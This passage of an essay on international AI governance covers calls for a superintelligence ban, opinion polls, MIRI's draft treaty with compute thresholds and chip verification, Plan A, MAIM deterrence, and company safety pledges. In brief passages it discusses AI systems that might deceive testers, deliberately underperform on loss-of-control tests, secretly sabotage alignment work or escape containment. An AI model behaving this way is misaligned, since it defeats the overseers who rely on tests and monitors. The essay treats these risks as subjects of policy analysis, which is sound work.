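Much depends on whether safety methods developed on weaker models will work on stronger ones. Critics point out that today's models mostly do what people ask and that researchers improve them by studying their failures. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system clever enough to deceive its testers would not show them its failures. In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, Gyges rejects the premise that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone. Gyges thinks AI resembles physics or biology, perhaps with greater dangers, and that people can manage its risks in similar ways.

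If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, racing makes catastrophe certain. Both states in the two-state game then get −10 whenever either races, so neither can gain by racing, even if its rival has already started. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent should still hold back if there is more than a 15 percent chance that its rival will too. The argument could therefore do more for cooperation than either scenario, but only among people who believe it, and a government that puts the danger at 5 percent will race regardless.

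### The call for a ban

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a much stronger demand. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, at least until there is both broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable and strong public support.

The first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Steve Wozniak. They were an odd mixture politically, including Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, who had advised Obama and Biden; Prince Harry; and the retired admiral Mike Mullen. The Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang also signed. More than 100,000 people have since added their names.

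The 2023 letter called for a six-month pause, while the ban proposed in the new statement has no end date. The ban would apply only to superintelligence, so companies could keep improving ordinary products, but the statement gives no test for telling when a system is getting close. Neither document explains how countries would check on one another.

Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed the 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction but not the demand for a ban. They may have thought a ban unworkable, or feared that only responsible companies would obey it.

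### What the public thinks

Polls by Pew, Gallup, Ipsos and others show that Americans are worried about AI and would accept slower progress. A YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI found similar views in Britain.

| Poll | Sample and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 5,023 US adults, June 2025 | Feelings about the growing use of AI in daily life | 50% more concerned than excited; 10% more excited |
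| Pew | Over 28,000 adults in 25 countries, early 2025 | The same | Median of 34% more concerned; 16% more excited |
| Ipsos | 32 countries, spring 2024 | Whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 83% agreed in China; 39% in the United States |
| Gallup | 3,128 US adults, spring 2025 | Safety rules or faster development | 80% preferred rules, even if AI develops more slowly |
| YouGov for ControlAI | 2,344 British adults, January 2025 | Whether to prohibit AI smarter than humans | 60% in favour |
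| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, autumn 2025 | When anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% said only once it is proven safe, or never |

A more recent American poll had a similar result. In October 2026, AP-NORC reported that most adults thought AI was developing too fast. AP-NORC draws its samples from a panel built to represent American households.

These questions measure different things. People who are "more concerned than excited" may be thinking about jobs or scams, and people who think AI is developing too fast do not necessarily favor a particular remedy. Campaigners paid for the two polls on banning or delaying superhuman AI. Wording such as "proven safe" also encourages agreement, because few people would argue for releasing something unsafe.

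The Chinese figure is especially hard to interpret. Ipsos warns that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated or affluent than the population. Some people may also be reluctant to criticise a technology that their government promotes. People who like AI products can still want a treaty against the most dangerous ones. Pollsters have asked the Chinese public far less about such a treaty than about AI's benefits.

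Americans' concern about AI seems to extend to support for international agreement. In 2024 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave respondents a briefing and arguments for and against several policies before asking for their views. Majorities of both Republicans and Democrats supported an international agency to regulate large AI projects. This result is better evidence than answers to a one-line question, because respondents had heard the objections.

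But in the Gallup survey, about eight in ten Americans also thought it important for their country to have more advanced AI than others. Lack of trust is another obstacle. In Pew's 25 countries, a median of 37 percent trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and only 27 percent trusted China. A politician could use these polls to justify either a treaty or a race. Pollsters rarely ask voters to choose between a safety agreement and an American lead, so it is unclear which they value more.

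### Objections to the stories

Some academics think that such stories do harm, even when their authors mean well. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared a manifesto from MIRI with one from the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to develop as fast as possible, and one from DAIR, an institute that studies AI's present harms to marginalised people. They asked what future each text described, who would win and lose, what part technology played and how much choice people had.

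Oldenburg and Papyshev found that all three texts present the future as nearly fixed unless society adopts the author's remedy. MIRI's remedy is a global "off switch", Andreessen's is free markets, and DAIR's is a transfer of power to communities. They argue that this leaves governments with too few options. One of their examples is President Biden's reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which uses the size of a training run as a measure of danger and so neglects harm that depends on how people use a system. They would prefer governments to monitor AI's actual effects and keep adjusting the rules.

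The comparison exposes assumptions well but provides little evidence about influence. Three texts can't represent three movements, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers. They credit Britain's AI Security Institute with balancing long-term and current harms, which suggests that governments can listen to more than one story. Defenders of the warnings can also reply that monitoring actual effects works badly for a disaster that happens only once.

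Another critique, *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025), examines statements by the industry's leaders. Ordinary hype collapses when a product disappoints, but the paper argues that "deep hype" lasts because it promises to transform civilisation at some vague future date, so nobody can check its claims now. The uncertainty attracts investors, makes regulation look outdated and makes private companies look like the proper guardians of humanity's future. On this view, warnings of extinction also advertise the product by implying that it is immensely powerful.

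Kokotajlo and colleagues answer that superintelligence is "not just hype" and that they do not want to promote it. Their story also contains dated predictions that readers can check, and they have publicly revised their estimates. The theory fits Yudkowsky and Soares even less well, since investors would lose enormous sums if governments adopted the ban they propose. It fits company leaders better, and *AI 2027* relies on those leaders a little, since it opens with their predictions that artificial general intelligence would arrive within five years. AI's rapid progress since 2025 has made it harder to argue that the promises are empty, though a powerful technology can still be oversold.

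Some legal scholars argue that decades of films about murderous computers have made people too ready to believe in an AI uprising and to support a pause, which a government might then find hard to lift because voters get used to the status quo. Young and Carpenter's survey on killer robots offers little support for the claim about films, since reminding people of them had no significant effect overall. Status quo bias could also work against a pause, since rapid development is the status quo today. And the US government became more hostile to AI regulation in 2025, despite Americans' four decades of exposure to films such as *The Terminator*.

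### What officials read and what they did

The best-documented official reader of *AI 2027* is Vice President JD Vance. Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario as "read by millions", including Vance. The claim about Vance comes from his podcast interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025). Vance mentioned that he had read the paper by Kokotajlo, who had recently been a guest on the same podcast.

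When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know. He described an arms race with China and worried that if only America paused, it might end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI", meaning AI controlled by the People's Republic of China. Some critics concluded that *AI 2027* had worked as a warning about China. Others were encouraged that Vance had not ruled out a pause.

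Neither side can show that *AI 2027* changed Vance's mind. He had already warned the Paris summit about authoritarian AI in February 2025, two months before it appeared. His unease about the technology seems real. In May 2026 he called a papal encyclical on AI's dangers "profound", according to Inquirer's *Vance hails Pope Leo's AI encyclical as 'profound'*, and Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reports that some uses of AI disturb him. These remarks are evidence of his attitude, but policy went the other way. Axios contrasts his unease with the administration's support for deregulation and new data centres.

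A strong reaction may also be brief. Douthat told Kokotajlo on Interesting Times that he had dark thoughts for about two hours after reading the report, and then his attention returned to his job and children.

Members of Congress have used fiction more openly. At a hearing recorded in the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* and described it as humanity's last stand against a rogue AI army. He then warned that China was trying to dominate artificial general intelligence. But he also said he was working on a bill to prevent the release of both American and Chinese AI until people knew it was safe. Since he was already working on the bill, the film probably helped him explain an idea he already had.

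The witnesses at that hearing drew opposite lessons from the competition with China. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, warned that America could lose "if we take counsel of our fears" and slow down. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network distinguished the race with China for commercial and military advantage from a race towards superintelligence that set "humanity against time". He proposed that the United States compete hard in the first and hold narrow talks with Beijing about the second.

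Aschenbrenner's influence is equally hard to establish. Ivanka Trump recommended *Situational Awareness* to her followers in September 2024, two months before the congressional advisory commission proposed its Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence. The proposal resembles Aschenbrenner's, but analysts had been comparing AI to the atomic bomb for years. Better evidence would be a memo that cites the essays, or a record of an official changing position after reading them and acting on the new view.

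## Designs for a treaty on superintelligence, and the deterrence alternative

The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 did not explain how a ban would work. A month later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) offered the most detailed answer so far in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their 15 draft articles put the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want into legal language. The researchers think the halt might have to last for decades, and they admit that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to it.

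Some other writers want a treaty that allows more AI development, and others think countries could restrain each other without a treaty, by threatening sabotage.

### Who would be in charge

Any country could join the MIRI agreement, but it would be controlled by an Executive Council whose only initial members would be the United States and China. The council would act only when both agreed. It would supervise a technical body that tracks chips, approves training runs and updates the rules, and either country could veto that body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments accepted it.

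Amendments would bind every member as soon as the two governments agreed on them, whereas under most treaties an amendment binds only the countries that accept it. Other members, such as Brazil or Germany, could attend a review conference every three years but could not block a change. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects who leads in AI and that a small council can act quickly. They suggest that Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

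### What would become illegal

The draft defines superintelligence as AI so much better than people at mental work that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, and nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The draft therefore limits the amount of computation in a training run, which officials can estimate in advance:

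- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers must first show officials their code and data, and may use only methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the site and give written approval.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.

The agreement sets a lower cap, 10^23 FLOP, on further training of models that existed before it. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

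These limits are well below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Companies could keep selling these models but could not train their successors.

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found that suggested thresholds for regulation ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because they think guessing too high could kill everyone.

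### From a threshold to chips and days

An H100, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second in the 8-bit number format that developers often use for training. In practice a training run might achieve half of that, or about 8.5 × 10^19 operations per chip per day. At that rate, 10^24 operations would take one chip about 11,700 days, or ten chips about 1,170 days.

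| Number of H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 2 × 10^25 FLOP (about GPT-4's scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 40 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | 6.4 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | 234 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 23 days |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | 2.3 days |

The top row shows why the draft would make owners register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Few hobbyists own that much, and someone with a cluster just within the limit would need two years to complete a run large enough to break the ban.

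The weak point is that people could combine several small clusters. Ten groups with 16 chips each could reach 10^24 FLOP in 73 days, for about $5 million, if they could efficiently train one model together over the internet. This would be illegal, but ten rooms of computers are much harder to find than one data centre. The draft therefore also bans research into training methods that work across scattered sites.

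### Finding the chips

Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, register them and move the smaller ones into monitored buildings. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. The country would update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Under the timeline projected in an appendix to the draft, officials would reach clusters of over 10,000 chips on the first day and those of over 1,000 by day 10, but finding the smallest could take up to two years, well past the 120-day deadline.

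Sales records are the best place to start, because so few companies make AI chips. Investigators can compare what a manufacturer sold with what its customers declare. But smugglers' records are unreliable, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Even 100,000 H100s, if they were in one place, would be enough to cross the strict threshold in an afternoon.

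Satellites can find large data centres that are missing from the records. Ten thousand H100s use 7 megawatts before cooling, and their heat shows in infrared images. Transmission lines are visible too. A government might disguise a data centre as an aluminium smelter, which also uses a great deal of power, so inspectors would have to visit the smelters. These methods are much less useful for clusters of about 1,000 chips and nearly useless for clusters of 100.

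New chips would be easier to track than existing ones. Monitors would follow them from the factory to a registered building, and members could not sell them to countries outside the agreement. Continued access to chips would also be the main reward for joining. China's growing chip industry makes tracking harder, because foreign inspectors would need access to factories that the Chinese government considers strategic.

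Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial records as the most feasible methods, followed by remote sensing, inspections, and finally devices built into the chips, which need further research. They would also require cloud companies to identify their customers and report how much computing each one uses, much as banks report suspicious payments.

### Checking what the chips do

Finding a data centre does not reveal whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one (inference). One option is to limit how fast the chips can exchange data. Training with 2025 methods needed much faster connections than inference, so slow cables would allow only inference. Inspectors could also use cameras, measure power use, or ask the operator to declare each job and then rerun a sample to see whether the results match.

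Each of these checks has a weakness. New training methods may work with slower connections. Repeated jobs can give slightly different answers because the order of calculations affects rounding. Inspectors therefore have to allow small differences, which a cheat could try to exploit. Chips that report their own activity would be more convenient, but Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take another two to five years. Until then, inspectors would need to be on site, and operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not monitor.

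Dangerous inference is harder to detect than dangerous training, because a model doing research for its successor looks much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough for dangerous inference to matter much. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so a treaty written now would probably need to include monitoring of how companies use their models as well as how they train them.

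Military data centres add a political difficulty. At sensitive sites, the draft would give foreign inspectors less physical access and rely more on automatic checks. A government planning to cheat would therefore have a reason to call a site sensitive.

### What better algorithms do to a fixed threshold

Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP could achieve after three years what initially required 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than was used to train GPT-4. A model that required 100 times the legal limit when the treaty was signed could be trained within the limit about four years and two months later.

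Officials could keep lowering the threshold, but they would have to register smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress.

The draft would restrict research, because a treaty that limits only chips cannot last for decades as algorithms improve. Members would ban work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, along with the design of better AI chips. They would also ban funding, teaching and publishing such work. If the ban slowed algorithmic progress from threefold to 1.2-fold a year, the model that needed 100 times the limit would take 25 years to fit within it instead of four.

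It is also the hardest duty to verify. Leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them essential, so governments could follow many of these people. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors inside some organisations. But a researcher's own government could have someone sit in on the interviews, and a small group with a new idea might need only a few people and ordinary computers.

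Whistleblowers could report what inspectors miss. The draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that stop them from speaking, and would offer them and their families asylum. The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that this method has limits, since it ran for 17 years after the 1972 convention before a defector revealed its scale.

### Responding to violations

A member that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days. It could also request a surprise inspection, and the suspect would have 24 hours to open the site. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year.

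However, the Executive Council must approve a surprise inspection by consensus, so China or the United States could block one on its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries would still have their spies, but the rule weakens the agreement in the two countries that matter most. The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which Scher and colleagues borrowed the idea, makes such inspections much harder to stop, because three quarters of its 41-member council must vote against one.

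If a violation continued, members could impose sanctions and then take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A country with credible evidence could take these actions on its own, against members or non-members. It would have to publish its reasons and stop once the danger was over, and the council would review the action afterwards. The other members would promise in advance not to retaliate.

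A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but first it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Small countries might comply, but the United States and China seem very unlikely to.

### How a halt would end

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have spent years working out how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend (alignment) and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They would also want strong protection against misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to build the new systems.

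Researchers would have to show that their methods worked on superintelligence without building one, or even building models much stronger than today's. Because the council acts by consensus, either government could also keep the restrictions in place for reasons unrelated to safety, for example because it had fallen behind and wanted the halt to continue.

### A treaty that waits for a warning

A conditional treaty would let AI development continue until somebody detected an agreed danger sign. Otto Barten, who runs the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, proposed one in TIME in November 2024. The United States, China and other members would promise to halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. National AI safety institutes would decide when that had happened. A company could continue if it showed a regulator that the chance of losing control was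 below a limit such as 0.002 percent a year.

Barten and his co-authors described a more detailed plan in their 2025 review. Institutes would examine every model above a compute threshold while it was still in training, with access to its inner workings. If they found the risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to stop the work. Separate auditors would check the company's security and management. Unlike MAGIC, the plan makes no exception for an international laboratory.

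A conditional treaty is attractive because governments can sign it without agreeing on how likely the danger is. In the payoff example from the first section, a state that put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent would race whatever its rival did. The same state might sign a conditional treaty, because it would expect the treaty's conditions never to be met. A 2025 opinion article in the South China Morning Post argued that such a treaty would also suit both experts who expected human-level AI within two or three years and those who did not expect it for a decade.

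But the disagreement returns when an institute has to raise the alarm. An American institute might have to declare the most valuable American model too dangerous to finish, based on tests whose results change with small differences in method. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's warning that tests cannot certify a system as safe, so a limit of 0.002 percent a year is far more precise than anything an institute could measure. China also has no single government laboratory to fill this role.

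One suggestion is to design tests that would convince a sceptical politician. For example, researchers could run a controlled trial of whether a model helps beginners carry out the steps needed to make a weapon, rather than check whether it can answer questions about biology. No equally clear test exists for loss of control, because a model that intended to escape would have a reason to do badly on one.

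Scher and colleagues think waiting is dangerous even with good tests. Once a company has trained a model that can automate AI research, governments must control everyone who runs it, which is harder than preventing its training. Chips also spread while governments wait. Their draft is safer if the danger is close or arrives suddenly, but the conditional treaty is much less burdensome if the danger is distant.

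### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, by Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project, recommends a course between a halt and a race. It is written as a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it, summarises the plot in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The US government behaves ideally in the story, while every other country acts as the team thinks it really would.

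After several alarming AI incidents in the late 2020s, an American president proposes joint regulation. China accepts because it has similar fears and because an enforced tie would be better than losing the race, as it currently is. The two governments take control of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them into data centres that each side can audit. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare.

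Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba continue to train models, but only up to a ceiling that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the most brilliant people. Millions of copies then work on alignment inside guarded data centres, whose connections to the outside world are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Other AI systems watch everything the copies do. The governments allow stronger AI only when researchers are confident of the results.

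Alexander gives several reasons not to stop for longer. Arms control agreements often collapse, as New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, did in 2026. Better chips and algorithms will eventually let a university train a dangerous model. The team also expects to find only 98.5 percent of existing chips, so a government could use the rest in a secret project. The team estimates that such a project would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

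The small percentage is less reassuring under the MIRI draft. If a country had the equivalent of one million H100s, 1.5 percent would be 15,000 chips, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in 19 hours. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the number of hidden chips, whatever their share of the total. Plan A can tolerate more hidden chips because its legal projects keep advancing ahead of any secret one.

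The deeper disagreement is about using AI to solve alignment. Scher and colleagues call this an "irresponsible gamble", because early human-level systems may be unable to do the work or may secretly do it badly. Plan A relies on containing those systems even if they are untrustworthy. Containing human-level systems seems more plausible than containing a superintelligence, but systems as capable as brilliant people might still escape, and there would be millions of them.

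Critics have focused on the politics. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A contains no procedure for making decisions. If American scientists thought it safe to raise the ceiling and Chinese scientists did not, the two governments would need a rule for resolving the disagreement. Under the MIRI draft, the limits would stay unchanged. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the terms that would attract China, including access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington would be least likely to accept. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment, and inspections cannot settle which country should be ahead.

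### Sabotage instead of a treaty

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM probably the most widely discussed answer to the danger that an AI race could lead to war.

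The deterrence argument is that a government has a strong reason to stop a rival that is about to build superintelligence. The rival may dominate everyone else if it succeeds, and everyone may suffer if it loses control of the system. Data centres are also easy to damage. The government could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly attack the computers or their power supply, and finally bomb the building. A rival that expects this has little reason to try to build superintelligence.

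Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believed this already described relations between the great powers. They wanted governments to make these relations more stable by explaining in advance what they would do, and by building large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

MAIM has an advantage over every treaty in this section because it does not depend on a shared fear of AI. A government that dismisses the risk of losing control of AI may still worry about an American or Chinese monopoly on superintelligence. MAIM also requires no trust. In the payoff example, the threat of sabotage reduces what a lone racer can expect to gain.

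Deterrence depends on detection. Satellites can detect a large data centre but not the results its computers have produced. In the earlier hypothetical case of the American company with a research model, a Chinese spy would have to learn of a test result that the US government did not know about. Deterrence can still work under some uncertainty, because a developer cannot be sure its secret is safe. But a government that often suspects the wrong projects will either attack them or stop believing its own spies.

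Sabotage is also hard to time. An early attack looks like aggression against an ordinary company, but if a state waits too long, the model may already have been copied elsewhere. Even a well-timed attack may not achieve much. The computer worm Stuxnet, reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran went on enriching uranium. An AI company could restart from its last saved copy of the model. Developers who feared attack would also hide and protect their data centres, which would tempt rivals to strike before those defences were finished.

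Escalation is the most serious problem with mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Under mutual assured destruction, a country threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas MAIM requires it to act first, in peacetime, against a nuclear-armed rival. Secret sabotage would be less provocative than a missile strike, but large training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, and a nervous government could mistake such a failure for an attack.

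Defenders of MAIM can reply that powerful countries will consider sabotage whether or not anyone names it, and that clear rules are better than improvisation. Scher and colleagues justify Protective Actions the same way. Their draft adds inspectors, agreed limits and a promise not to retaliate, which would make deterrence less likely to go wrong. MAIM could usefully support a treaty, but relying on it instead of a treaty is dangerous.

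### Keeping options open

Two RAND publications from 2026 advise the United States not to base its whole strategy on one forecast. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the country able to survive surprises, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. This would require a more resilient AI industry and defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces. A country that can recover from falling behind has less reason to panic when it thinks a rival is about to succeed.

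*A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence* describes seven possible strategies, according to a summary in *Import AI 473* by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Three accept that advanced AI will exist: the United States could dominate its development, develop it jointly with others, including China, or prepare society for it. Three are forms of denial: a verified global moratorium, an American halt backed by force against foreign projects, and hardened settlements where some people could survive if everything else failed. The last is simply to accelerate AI development.

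The best choice depends on facts nobody yet knows, including how near the danger is, whether people can live safely with superintelligence, whether countries can restrain themselves, whether one country could gain a decisive lead, and whether technology controls can stop a rival. RAND therefore recommends a "Freedom of Action" strategy, under which the government would spend money now on AI safety, monitoring AI at home and abroad, emergency plans, and the technology to verify a future agreement. Clark thinks actual American policy mostly resembles acceleration.

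This is sensible advice for a government that cannot agree on the danger, and following it would fund things that every treaty needs. IFP, a Washington think tank, similarly recommends using the government's AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. But a halt becomes harder to enforce as chips spread and algorithms improve, so a government that keeps developing AI while it waits for more information gradually loses the option of a moratorium.

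### Objections to a halt

The most common objection is that countries would cheat, and the gaps in verification make this a fair concern. Supporters can answer that inspectors don't have to find every chip, as long as any project large enough to matter is so likely to be discovered that a government would not risk it. This answer works better for secret projects than for open ones. If a country with 100,000 registered H100s expelled the inspectors, it could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the legal limit, in about four months, and the rest of the world would have to respond within that time. Scher and colleagues accept this danger because destroying the chips would also destroy the useful services that run on them. They mention the option of installing switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's clusters.

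A halt would also delay new medicines and other discoveries. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models and develop specialised ones, and they argue that most benefits would be delayed rather than lost. But people could die during the delay from diseases that better AI might have cured. Plan A is more attractive on this point. Rodriguez and Cox report that the economy would still roughly double every year on its slower path, and in the story each person's share of the wealth reaches $1.6 million a year by 2035. Those figures depend on the team's own economic model, and they don't apply to the MIRI proposal, which would forbid the AI systems that produce the growth.

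*Pacing the Frontier*, a research agenda that Clark summarises, adds that restrictions can be hard to remove, as with nuclear power. Computing power may also become cheaper during a slowdown, so AI could improve suddenly when the slowdown ends. The MIRI draft restricts chip research and allows limits on production to prevent this, which makes the halt more expensive.

The third worry is concentrated power. Under the MIRI draft, two governments would decide which AI research the world may do, and their officials would track individual scientists. An authoritarian government could use the same powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This is a strong argument against an unregulated race, but a weaker one against domestic regulation or a conditional treaty, both of which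 would require less surveillance.

A ban may ultimately depend on bombing countries that break it. Scher and colleagues cite attacks on weapons programmes in Iraq and Iran as precedents, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The evidence for an attack can also be wrong, as it was in 2003, when the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist. Force can also make inspection harder. Eight months after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA was still asking for access to them.

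Scher and colleagues respond that states already claim a right to defend themselves in this way, and that written conditions would make the use of force rarer and easier to judge. The conditions might restrain a careful government, but they would also give a reckless one a new legal argument, since any member could decide for itself that the evidence was credible and the council would review the attack only afterwards.

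## Cooperation between AI companies, 2018 to 2026

Companies could slow down without waiting for a treaty, and OpenAI promised something close to that in its 2018 Charter. It said it would stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. The promise would typically apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

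Only OpenAI would judge whether a rival met these conditions, and it has never publicly said that one did. It came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, when the directors who had just dismissed Sam Altman asked Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Amodei declined, and Altman returned within days. It isn't clear that the Charter played any part.

OpenAI cited the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) as one way its structure encouraged safety. After the company reorganised as a more conventional business in 2025, Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the change, still listed the promise as in force in its *November update*. But Altman left it out of *Our principles* (2026), writing instead that OpenAI expected periods when it would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. The old Charter stayed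 on OpenAI's website, so the status of the promise is unclear.

Keeping its 2018 commitment would have become extremely expensive for OpenAI. In 2018 it was a non-profit with no commercial product to give up. By April 2026 Anthropic's valuation had reached $800 billion, about the same as OpenAI's (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*).

### Pledges to governments

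In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to have both their own staff and outsiders test new models before release, to share information about risks and to protect the weights of unreleased models. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

The White House appointed nobody to check whether companies kept their voluntary commitments on AI. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded all 16 companies on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company may have good security that it doesn't describe in public, so these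 grades measure openness better than compliance.

Five days after the White House announcement, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety research and good practice. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum has published advice on testing and helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside research. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. They do this privately, so outsiders can't judge how much they share. The forum has no power to delay a member's model, so it is at most a confidence-building measure.

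The companies went further at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen of them, including Zhipu AI from China, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025, and four more joined later. Each company would decide what level of severe risk was intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks in 2025, though xAI had at first published only a draft. The companies chose their own thresholds and tests, and nobody had the authority to settle disputes about them. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a full safety report, 60 British politicians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them.

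Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, arguing that stopping while others continued would not help anyone. Both companies followed the logic of the two-state game in the first section, in which a state does not benefit from holding back once its rival races.

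In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and be more open about their work, but not to set thresholds for severe risks or abandon a model that crossed one. Zhipu AI signed both sets of commitments, but neither gave Chinese and American companies a way to check on each other.

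### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The companies published the results on 27 August.

OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, but that o3 behaved at least as well as the Claude models overall.

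Rivals make good testers because they have the expertise to find faults and no reason to hide them. But all six models were already on the market, and neither company had promised to withdraw a model that did badly. Companies that agreed to slow down would need to know what their rivals were still training, and they could not learn that by testing finished products.

### What competition law allows

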